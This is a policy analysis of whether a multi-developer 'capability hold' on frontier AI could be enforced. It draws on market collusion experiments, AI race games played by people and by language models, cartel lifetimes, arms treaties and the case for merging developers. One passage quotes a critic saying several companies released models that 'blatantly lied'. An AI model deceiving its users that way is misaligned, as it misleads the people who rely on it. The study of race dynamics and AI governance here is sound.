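The cartel condition and Barrett's treaty model describe what rational players could do. Economists test how people actually behave by paying volunteers to run imaginary firms that share a market. The firms all earn more if they all hold back, by producing less or charging more, but each can gain for a while by producing more or charging less than the others. Holding back in these games is like keeping a capability hold, although economists call it collusion because it harms customers in a real market.

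### Two, three and four firms

*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) tested markets with two to five firms. Participants chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The same people stayed together for 25 rounds and could not talk to each other. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) reanalysed results from 26 of these markets, with 90 participants, and added a new experiment in which 212 students formed 71 markets of two, three or four firms and played 60 rounds. Some groups chose how much to produce and others chose prices.

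Horstmann's measure of cooperation is 0% when the price is what it would be if each firm pursued only its own profit in a single round, and 100% when the price is what a monopolist would charge. A negative score means the firms competed harder than self-interest required.

| Experiment | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues, firms choose output | 40% | 3% | 7% | −11% |
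| Horstmann, firms choose output | 63% | 40% | 28% | not tested |
| Horstmann, firms choose prices | 83% | 61% | 43% | not tested |

In the markets run by Huck and colleagues, adding a third firm ended nearly all cooperation. Cooperation declined more gradually in Horstmann's experiment. On average, a third firm lowered the score by 20 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A fourth lowered it by another 14 points, but groups varied so much that this could have been chance. Earlier experiments showed the same pattern more strongly. Markets with two firms scored 26 to 35 points higher than those with three, while markets with three and four firms scored within about five points of each other. But only three of those earlier studies tested both three and four firms.

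Horstmann concluded in 2016 that three firms compete as hard as four. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) instead concluded that cooperation falls from two firms to three and again from three to four. It drew on earlier studies and two experiments with 368 participants, and found the decline among unequal firms as well as equal ones. The drop from two firms to three is therefore well established, while the drop from three to four is probably real but harder to detect.

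Whether the decline looks sudden or gradual also depends on the baseline. If 0% instead means that firms sell at cost, the scores for Huck and colleagues' markets fall fairly steadily, from 80% to 52%, 44% and 26%. Part of that fall would happen without any change in cooperation, because even a selfish firm holds back a little output to keep the price up, and it has less reason to do so when it has more rivals. In Horstmann's output experiment, selfish firms would have scored 75% on this measure with two firms, 60% with three and 50% with four. The original measure is therefore better for judging how much an agreement adds, while this one is better for judging total restraint.

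### What changes when firms can talk

The firms in those experiments had to cooperate without communicating, whereas developers could negotiate a hold. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) tested how much talking helps, using 168 students in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Each firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price took all the customers. Undercutting by one unit could therefore win the whole market, as in the standard cartel condition. The main groups played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

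| | Two firms | Four firms | Six firms | Eight firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price without talking | 50 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Average price with talking | 94 | 81 | 65 | 55 |
| Share of rounds with talking in which the lowest price was 99 or 100 | 75% | 77% | 53% | 36% |
| Chance of returning to 99 or 100 in the round after a lower price, with talking | 19% | 12% | 13% | 5% |

Cooperation collapsed somewhere between two and four firms without talking, but declined gradually with it. In the markets with talking, each extra pair of firms lowered the average price by 10 to 16 points. There were only six markets of each size, and they varied widely. The overall decline is statistically clear, but the only individual comparison that is also clear is the one between two firms and eight.

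These results also test the cartel condition. From the 20th round of each part onward, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing after each round, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. At that value, the condition implies that six firms can just manage to keep prices high and eight cannot. Yet four silent firms competed almost as hard as they could, while eight firms that talked kept the price above half the maximum. Talking didn't change the payoffs, so it must have helped in other ways, such as by letting firms settle on a price and reassure each other. The cartel condition therefore predicts cooperation poorly, even when its assumptions about profits are correct.

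Talking raised prices most in markets with four firms, by 75 points, compared with 43 for two firms and 54 for eight. Two firms already kept prices fairly high without talking, so they had less to gain from it. If AI developers behave similarly, legal limits on talks between competitors could weaken a capability hold most in a group about the size of today's, which has roughly five developers able to train a frontier model.

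The benefit also lasted after the talking stopped. Fonseca and Normann let some four-firm groups talk first and then play in silence. These groups averaged a price of 67 in the silent rounds. Groups that never talked averaged about 6, even in the second part of the experiment, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. A limited period in which developers could legally negotiate might therefore help them even after it ended.

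Large groups were worse at recovering from a breakdown. Once the price had dropped below 99, two firms had about a one-in-five chance of restoring it in the next round, and eight firms had a one-in-twenty chance. This matters for any hold that a false alarm might interrupt.

None of these markets had twenty firms, and estimates for twenty depend heavily on the method of extrapolation. If the price when firms could talk kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero at about 16 firms. If it kept falling by the same percentage for every two firms added, it would still be about 19 with twenty firms. The experiment supports the view that coordination is harder for eight firms than for four, but it doesn't show whether twenty firms could manage it.

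### Whether numbers or temptation cause the decline

Adding firms to a market usually changes the payoffs too, because each firm has a smaller share to protect. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the effect of group size from the effect of payoffs in an experiment with 360 participants and 20 rounds. In the ordinary version of their game, a firm's profit depended on its rivals' total output, and groups of two firms cooperated more than groups of four. In the other version, profit depended on the rivals' average output, which kept the rewards for cooperating and for cheating the same in every group. Average output and profit in that version did not depend on whether there were two, three or four firms.

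The number of firms still affected how much choices varied. Small groups made more cooperative choices but also more fiercely competitive ones, so a hold between two developers might be less predictable than one among four.

Experiments in which people contribute to a common fund support the same conclusion. Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe one, published by Isaac and Walker in 1988, in which people contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four. The difference disappeared when each person received the same return on a contribution in both group sizes.

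An older market experiment suggests that the temptation to cheat may not be the whole explanation. In 1968, Dolbear and colleagues gave groups of two and four firms the same balance between the gain from cooperating and the gain from cheating. By Horstmann's measure, cooperation still fell from 30% with two firms to −4% with four. Firms in that experiment set prices instead of output, which may account for some of the disagreement.

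On balance, these experiments support reducing what a developer can gain from a breach, although twenty developers could still find it harder to coordinate than five. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's result is little reassurance if a breach can win a developer the whole market, because the temptation to breach then differs between groups.

### Longer play, faster reactions and experienced managers

Most of these experiments last about an hour, which may be too short for people to learn to cooperate. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had groups play for 1,200 rounds. The groups competed hard for the first 50, as in earlier studies, but then began to hold back. Pairs ended up cooperating almost fully, and groups of three also cooperated well on average. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found the same for pairs over 1,200 rounds, but none of their four-firm markets settled into cooperation. Short experiments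 may therefore show the biggest drop in cooperation at the wrong group size, since with enough practice three firms behave more like two than like four.

Developers might not get that much practice. A firm in an experiment can be undercut hundreds of times and start afresh each time, but a single breach of a hold could give one developer a permanent lead or cause a disaster.

Participants also see exactly what their rivals have done, usually as soon as each round ends. Horstmann tested faster feedback in an experiment with 240 students in groups of two and three. Some played in rounds that took about 30 seconds on average. Others could change their price or output at any moment, and rivals saw the change within a fifth of a second. Under the cartel condition, faster detection should increase cooperation, but the score was about 11 points lower with the faster feedback. Adding a third firm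 lowered it by 18 points. Earlier experiments had found that very fast feedback increased cooperation, so its effect is unsettled. Both versions were far more transparent than a real hold would be, and neither included false alarms or hidden moves.

The stakes were small, with Fonseca and Normann's students earning an average of £13.71. Business experience may also matter. Horstmann's reanalysis includes a 2014 experiment that Waichman and colleagues ran with both managers and students. Among the managers, pairs scored −5% and groups of three scored −6%. The third firm made almost no difference, but only because the managers hardly cooperated even in pairs. The experiment had just 21 groups of managers, so it is weak evidence about how chief executives would behave.

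### People in a two-company AI race

Market experiments have no equivalent of a dangerous AI model, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) included a risk of failure in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company furthest ahead won a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. But a winner that had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had made that choice, multiplied by a maximum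 of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but found practically no difference. People's general willingness to gamble, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices either.

The payoffs suggest one reason why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always plays safe. A player who chooses unsafe development once wins the prize and, even with a maximum risk of 90%, has only a 10% chance of a setback. The player's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if both players always play safe. A single unsafe choice was therefore tempting at every level of maximum risk, unless the rival responded.

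Players seemed to respond to their rivals' choices. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after the other player had just done so. Falling behind also made players take more risks, but the evidence for this effect is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, a result barely distinguishable from chance. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead no longer lowered these odds.

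The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed. In the type of analysis they had planned, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third. That estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

If developers react in the same way, those that expect their rivals to retaliate have more reason to comply with a hold, but one breach, or a false report of one, could set off a race. The experiment may understate people's caution, because a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. Participants did not have to fear a rival's carelessness, whereas developers would if an AI disaster could harm them all.

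### Language models in races with up to five companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. With two companies, the models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%, and three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

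Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. Every company in a race used the same model.

| Share of unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Both models took the most risks in groups of four companies, so risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. Even a steady rise would have been hard to attribute to group size, because the instructions became longer and the payoffs changed too. When every company played safe, each earned 0.33 per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four and lost 0.2 in a group of five. Pham and colleagues therefore don't treat these figures as the effect of group size alone. They ran no matching races with two companies.

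The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the number of companies. In separate tests, Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's leader from very cautious to very willing to gamble. Across seven models, this change raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The largest difference between group sizes was 11 points.

It is also unclear how well such models understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

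GPT-5-nano's choices also followed a different pattern from people's. In an analysis of what predicted unsafe choices in two-company races, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but 4% for GPT-5-nano. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the size of its lead or deficit, at 44%. Its races are therefore a poor guide to how the head of a company would respond to a rival's breach.

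## What cartels and treaties show about numbers

The groups in the market and race experiments had at most eight members and played for small stakes. Cartels and arms treaties provide evidence on larger groups with far more to lose. If restraint always failed above some number of parties, cartels of twenty companies would collapse sooner than cartels of two, and treaties would last only if they had very few signatories.

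### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews samples of 23 to 1,348 cartels and case studies of 19 industries. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, but many collapsed within a year, and 12% to 37% lasted at least ten. De Beers's diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

The cartels in the case studies ranged from two rayon producers to more than 500 American brewers. In eight of the industries, the cartels never had more than eight members, and in seven others they had at least 15. The median of the industries' average cartel lifetimes is just under eight years for the small cartels and eight years for the large ones. The mean is higher for the small cartels, 19 years against 11, mostly because shipping and cement cartels lasted so long. But a Swedish brewing cartel with between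 23 and 193 members lasted 50 years.

Larger samples don't show a consistent effect either. In Richard Posner's 1970 study of American price-fixing cases, 52% of cartels with up to ten members lasted six years or more, compared with 64% of larger ones. Only 28 of the cartels had more than ten members, so the difference could be due to chance. Another American study also found that cartels with more members lasted longer, while a third found no clear pattern.

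A cartel's market share was a better predictor of how long it lasted than its number of members. All three studies that tested market share found that cartels with a larger share lasted longer. For a capability hold, this suggests that leaving out a capable developer may do more harm than adding another willing one.

A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), analysed 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had between two and 35 members (7.4 on average) and lasted an average of 8.1 years. The number of members had no detectable effect on the risk that a cartel would collapse by itself or that the authorities would break it up.

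*Polycentric governance in collusive agreements* (Schmal, 2024) found a similar result in 191 cartels that authorities around the world uncovered between 2012 and 2018. The central estimate implies that a cartel with twenty members lasts about 50% longer than one with two, but allowing for chance, it could last anywhere from 13% shorter to about two and a half times as long. By comparison, the standard cartel condition requires twenty companies to notice a breach more than 13 times as quickly as two.

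The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since some estimates for Korean cartels suggest that larger ones end sooner. But no sample shows a number of members above which cartels reliably fail.

### Why these samples may hide an effect

Researchers who study illegal cartels mostly see the ones that authorities caught, and they see only groups that managed to form a cartel. Suppose 100 pairs of companies and 100 groups of twenty each consider fixing prices. If 60 of the pairs and ten of the large groups reach an agreement, and every agreement lasts seven years, a study of cartel lifetimes would find no difference between pairs and large groups, even though the large groups were only one-sixth as likely to form a cartel.

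The samples may also leave out some of the most successful small groups. Two or three companies can sometimes keep prices high just by watching each other, without meetings or messages that a prosecutor could use as evidence.

Large cartels often depend on trade associations, which keep records and attract attention. In the 2010 study, a trade association made a cartel less likely to collapse on its own but more likely to end through prosecution. Large cartels that use an association may therefore appear in the samples more often than equally successful small ones. Schmal adds that small cartels may be better at destroying evidence of their early years, so their recorded lifetimes could be too short.

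Long-lasting cartels may also gain members. High prices keep weaker companies in business and attract new ones, and the cartel may invite these companies to join. If a study records membership only when a cartel ends, a large membership could then wrongly appear to have helped the cartel last. A hold could produce the same pattern if followers caught up with the leaders and joined the agreement.

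Finland offers a sample that doesn't depend on prosecutors, because cartels were legal there until the 1990s. According to the American Economic Association, companies voluntarily registered more than 900 of them between 1959 and 1993. *Cartels Uncovered*, by Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, used the register to estimate how many others existed, and found that cartels tended to persist once they had formed. By 1990, almost every manufacturing industry had one.

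The Finnish evidence suggests that restraint between competitors can be common and durable when the law allows it, but it is less informative about groups of twenty. In *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, Hyytinen and colleagues examined 898 of the registered agreements and found that manufacturers most often divided up markets or products, in many cases between just two companies.

### How large cartels stay together

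Levenstein and Suslow reviewed recent international cartels in 2006 and found that every cartel with more than about half a dozen companies had help from an industry association or a government. These organisations did some of the work that a central inspector would do under a hold. Several European cartels sent figures on their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company that combined them and returned the totals.

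Some large cartels also divided themselves into smaller groups. In the 1950s, about forty American manufacturers of electrical equipment fixed prices on twenty products. For many of the products, senior executives settled the broad terms and sales managers handled the details. The switchgear managers used a formula, supposedly based on the phases of the moon, to decide which company would win each order, and the winner changed every two weeks.

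Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study found that compensation works better than retaliation. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance what to do when a company sold more than its share, and those cartels were less likely to collapse. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that finished the year well above its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels that retaliated against cheating were more likely to collapse, although retaliation may have been a symptom of deeper disagreements.

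Real cartels tolerate much minor cheating, which casts doubt on models in which a single breach ends cooperation forever. A hold could similarly require a developer that exceeded its computing allowance to give up part of its next one. But this penalty could not undo a breach that had already produced a dangerous model.

### What ends them

Secret cheating ended fewer than 10% of the cartels in the case studies. New competitors ended just over a third, and disputes over terms ended about a quarter. Wars ended 15%, and legal action ended slightly more than 10%. Studies of larger samples attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating and disagreement, but they usually count the two together.

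New competitors are the cartel equivalent of followers that a hold doesn't cover. Chinese producers increased their share of the vitamin B6 market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up soon afterwards. The danger grows the longer a cartel lasts, because high prices attract outsiders and they have more time to enter.

One member's departure can also lead others to leave. *When Do Firms Leave Cartels?* (Hellwig and Hüschelrath, 2018) found that companies were more likely to leave a cartel if others had already left, and that each departure made a complete breakdown much more likely. Companies also left more often when demand was growing quickly, as it is for AI.

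The finances of the weakest member matter too. In the 2010 study, cartels were more likely to collapse if at least one company earned too little to pay the interest on its debts. Such a company can't afford to wait for future profits. Several AI developers depend on investors to fund their spending, so one developer running out of money could threaten a hold more than several that are financially secure.

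### Four treaties and a contrast

Treaties resemble a capability hold more than cartels do, because treaty members restrain a dangerous activity and often agree to inspections. The table compares four cases with different numbers of members, and adds the Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members but no inspectors. Figures for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, are rough annual totals for the early 2020s.

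| Agreement | Members | Members with real capacity | What others could check | Inspection effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | 5 | Figures that navies exchanged about their ships | No inspectors | Limits on battleships mostly held until the treaty ended in 1936 |
| New START, 2011 | 2 | 2 | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
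| IAEA safeguards | About 190 states | About 30 with nuclear power plants, and fewer able to make material for a bomb | Nuclear material, mainly at declared sites | About 3,000 visits and €150 million | Several secret breaches, and one member left and built a bomb |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 198 | A few countries made most of the chemicals | National reports and measurements of the air | No treaty inspectors | About 99% of the controlled chemicals phased out |
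| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Nearly 190 | Unknown | Voluntary reports | No inspectors and about four office staff | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |

The number of members is a poor guide to whether an agreement will succeed. The Montreal Protocol, which has 198, has nearly achieved its aim, while the agreement with the fewest members has expired. Many countries will join an agreement that requires little of them, as in Scott Barrett's treaty model. Most of the protocol's members had never made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so complying took them little effort.

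### Why two parties were not enough

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two countries kept a shared database of their weapons, notified each other of changes and inspected each other's sites. The treaty's designers made this system cheaper and easier to run than the one under the earlier START treaty.

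The way the treaty counted weapons mattered as much as the number of inspections. START had credited every missile of a given type with the same number of warheads, however many it carried, so its last data exchange, in July 2009, showed the United States with over 5,900 deployed warheads when the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that under New START each side had to declare the number of warheads on each missile, and inspectors could check it. A hold would face the same problem as START if its measure of capability didn't match what models could do.

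The treaty worked well at first. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of one type and eight of another, according to the official table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reported that both countries used all 18 in 2011. Together they went on to make 328 inspections.

Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Even so, NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, both countries were still complying and exchanging notifications. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and ending Russian inspections.

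The US State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia complied with New START in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* reports that the department nevertheless had high confidence that Russia hadn't gone far over the limits. It thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could therefore rule out a large breach without inspections, but not a small one. Missing a small breach could matter more with AI, because one extra model could defeat the purpose of a hold, while a few extra warheads change very little for nuclear forces of that size.

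The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries were not talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that talks on a replacement still hadn't begun in late September.

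Having only two parties made it easy to divide up the inspections and to see who had stopped cooperating, but it didn't protect the treaty from a war or from the rise of a third nuclear power. A hold between the United States and China would likewise be vulnerable to a war or to the rise of a third AI power.

### How five navies restrained themselves

The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest of these cases to an agreement among five capable developers. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign observers could watch.

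The navies kept competing in cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each one but not the number. They built more of them, most just under the maximum size. A hold that limited pretraining but not reinforcement learning would similarly encourage developers to compete in reinforcement learning. In 1930 the five countries tried to close the gap, but cruiser limits were harder to agree on, and only three countries, the United States, Britain and Japan, accepted the new ones.

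Some countries also cheated on size. Italy's cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the 10,000-ton limit, but the British confirmed this only in 1936, when the ship needed repairs at Gibraltar. When nobody had a right to inspect, a breach of about a tenth could stay hidden for years, even on a ship that large.

The treaty ended because Japan left, not because of cheating. Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States, and announced its withdrawal in 1934. Under the treaty's rules, one country's departure ended the agreement for all five. Each extra member of such an agreement is another government that could end it, even if monitoring is perfect.

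### What a central inspector adds

One inspectorate can cover far more parties than the twenty developers in the popular claim. If every member of a group could inspect every other member 18 times a year, as under New START, two members would make up to 36 inspections a year, five up to 360 and twenty up to 6,840. The IAEA covers about 190 states with fewer than half as many visits as that group of twenty.

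It can do so partly because most of its members have little to inspect. About 100 states have so little nuclear material that they qualify for reduced checks. The workload depends much more on the number of sites with significant material, about 1,300 including smaller locations, than on the number of members. For a hold, the equivalent would be the number of large data centres.

Inspectors can miss breaches. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in states that accept them.

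Finding a breach doesn't guarantee a response either. In 1992, inspectors noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors found the mismatch. Any punishment depended on the UN Security Council, where each of five governments has a veto.

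The treaty lets those same five governments keep their nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. The system therefore mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. A hold would have to restrain the leading developers first, so the IAEA is a better model for inspecting followers than for persuading Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop.

The Montreal Protocol managed without inspectors because scientists can measure total emissions of the banned chemicals from the atmosphere, however many producers there are. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the breach without anyone's cooperation, but it took them more than five years.

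The treaty also made joining more attractive than staying out. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and richer countries have paid more than $4 billion to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. As in the longer-lasting cartels, compensation helped keep a large group together. It also helped that only a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell the substitutes instead.

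The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no equivalent of atmospheric measurements to reveal a breach. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Negotiators tried to add inspections but failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

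Together, the cases suggest that enforcement depends heavily on how visible a breach is and little on the total number of members. A central inspector helps most when a breach would otherwise stay hidden. The effect of increasing the number of capable members is harder to isolate, because none of these treaties restrained twenty roughly equal leaders. The closest evidence comes from large cartels, which had much less at stake.

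### How fast a breach becomes irreversible

The comparison with AI fails most seriously on speed. A company that discovers a rival's secret discount can match it within days, and both can return to the agreed price later. When a country built an illegal battleship, its rivals had several years to respond. The CFC-11 breach lasted for years, but the ozone layer could still recover afterward.

Those five years are longer than the about 34 months that even two developers could tolerate in the standard cartel case. The Montreal Protocol survived because the breach gave its perpetrators only a small profit and took little from anyone else. But a developer that secretly trained a model above the held level could use it to speed up its own research, and anyone who obtained a copy could keep it, so ending the breach would not restore the earlier situation.

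Nuclear safeguards are the closest parallel to this problem. A state that already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium might need only weeks to turn it into a bomb, so the IAEA traditionally aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb within about a month. For material that needs more processing first, it allows up to a year. These deadlines depend on how quickly a state could build a bomb, not on how many states there are.

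Inspecting each developer monthly would mean 24 visits a year for two developers, 60 for five and 240 for twenty. Even 240 is less than a tenth of what the IAEA does, though a thorough inspection of an AI company takes much longer than most nuclear visits. Speed is a bigger problem than workload. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal the material a state needs before it can build a bomb, while a developer's chips may be doing permitted work until the day a forbidden training run begins.

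Chips are still the closest equivalent to nuclear material or CFCs, because very few factories make the most advanced ones, however many companies want to train models. But better training methods would steadily reduce the number of chips needed to breach a hold.

The difference in speed also affects how members can safely leave. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other navies time to plan new ships. A notice period in a capability hold would protect the remaining developers only if inspectors could stay inside the departing company until the period ended.

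## Whether merging developers makes a hold easier to enforce

If more developers make a hold harder to enforce, merging some of them could make it easier. A merger also makes the remaining developers larger and changes who runs them, and both changes affect whether the hold would last.

The fullest analysis of whether to merge developers is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought. The paper compares one American-led project with several and concludes that it is very unclear whether one would be better. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be worse, because it would concentrate too much power. The paper isn't about a hold, but most of its arguments bear on enforcing one.

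So far the question is hypothetical. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of forecasts by the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, found that by May 2026 no laboratories had merged voluntarily and the US government hadn't used its emergency powers to combine laboratories into a single project.

### Fewer decisions and less rivalry

A merged developer makes one decision about whether to keep the hold. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of being unwilling to keep it, merging five into one cuts the chance that at least one is unwilling from 23% to 5%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. A merger could put that actor under more careful management.

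A merger could also put a careful developer under reckless management. In the earlier example, four developers are each 99% likely to be willing and a fifth is 60% likely, so the chance that all five are willing is 58%. If the five merge into two and cautious managers run both, the chance that both are willing rises to 98%. If the fifth developer's managers run one of the two, it rises only to 59%.

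Merging also removes the reward for beating a former rival. In Gan's model, the hurdle for accepting a month of delay falls from 8.3% with three developers to 0.25% with one, which is also the hurdle under a common rule.

Forethought replies that teams may race each other inside a single project. Five laboratories under one owner could still compete for chips, bonuses and promotion. Their shared management could order all five to stop, which no company can do to a rival, but a team could still breach the hold by hiding its work.

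*Should there be just one western AGI project* also points out that competition can improve safety. Rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, and to build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer. A critic in the paper's online discussion saw little sign of this, saying that several companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers used them anyway because the models were more capable.

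The same critic made another argument for merging, which would apply even if developers weren't rivals. Each separate attempt to build AGI risks disaster, and one misaligned AI might do more harm than several safe ones could prevent. If each attempt had a 5% chance of disaster, one attempt would be much safer than five. Nobody should be making such attempts during a hold, but the risk returns whenever the limit rises.

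One defender of having several projects replied that a single success might make up for the other projects' failures, because a laboratory that solved alignment could share its method or prove to governments that safe development was possible. The defender would rather have five projects of which two succeed than one project with a two-in-five chance of success, but conceded that a single project could become the better choice once AI could design world-ending weapons. Merging is therefore most attractive at the high capability levels where a hold matters most.

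### A larger lead to spend on waiting

A country with a long lead has time to wait, and pooling its computing power could lengthen that lead. In one ending of AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, the president shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to the leading company, according to a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*.

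Gan's model assumes that developers must quadruple their research computing to double their pace. As a rough estimate, five equal developers that pooled everything would therefore move about 2.2 times as fast as each did before. After a year, they would have gained about 15 months on a Chinese rival still moving at the original pace of one developer. If bureaucracy slowed the merged developer by a third, the gain would be only about six months.

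If the United States merged its AI developers, China could cancel the gain by merging its own. The Forethought paper says that an American merger would probably provoke China to speed up and try harder to steal models, and that China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

The merged developer would also have to spend that year racing, and might then find it hard to stop. People who propose national projects often want speed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for strong oversight but also argues that China's investments make speed imperative. A government that had created a project to beat China would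 face political resistance if it then wanted to wait.

Some supporters of a merger see bureaucracy as an advantage because it would slow everyone down. In the online discussion, one of them cited nuclear fusion, arguing that progress nearly stopped after governments concentrated their money on one large reactor design. Others replied that progress was slow because fusion needed better magnets and electronics. Even if bureaucracy does slow research, it may slow safety research as much as capability research.

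The case for merging across borders is stronger in one respect, because a joint American and Chinese project would remove a rivalry that no national law can. But the two governments seem unlikely to agree to one, and each could use what it learned there in a secret project at home.

### Inspection and theft

In the earlier example, merging five developers into two would cut the central inspector's costs by only 4%, because all 100 data centres would still need checking. The inspector could visit less often, though, because a hold between two equal developers can withstand a longer detection lag than a hold among five.

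The risk of theft is a better argument for merging. Thieves who want an advanced model need to break into only one developer, and will look for the weakest. A participant in the discussion supposed that an attack on any project has a 50% chance of success. With three projects, at least one attack would succeed 88% of the time. If the thieves had to divide their efforts, so that each attack had only a 33% chance, at least one would still succeed 70% of the time.

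But a single project would be a more valuable target, and might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready. It could also employ more people. Forethought gives the example of a government replacing three laboratories of 100 staff each with one project of 1,000. It expects that the US government could provide strong security for between two and five projects. If so, security is a reason to go from twenty developers to five, but a much weaker reason to go from five to one.

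A government project could also keep outsiders from breaching the hold by taking most of the computing power they would need. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes this as a de facto ban on frontier training elsewhere. Chip controls could do the same while leaving the companies separate, as they do in Plan A.

### Exposing and punishing a larger developer

Rivals can help enforce a hold because they have the knowledge to recognise a breach and a motive to report it. Suppose each rival independently has a 20% chance of noticing a breach that the inspector has missed, perhaps from a new employee or the behaviour of a product. With four rivals, the chance that at least one notices is 59%. Mergers that left only one rival would reduce that chance to 20%, and a sole developer would have no domestic rival.

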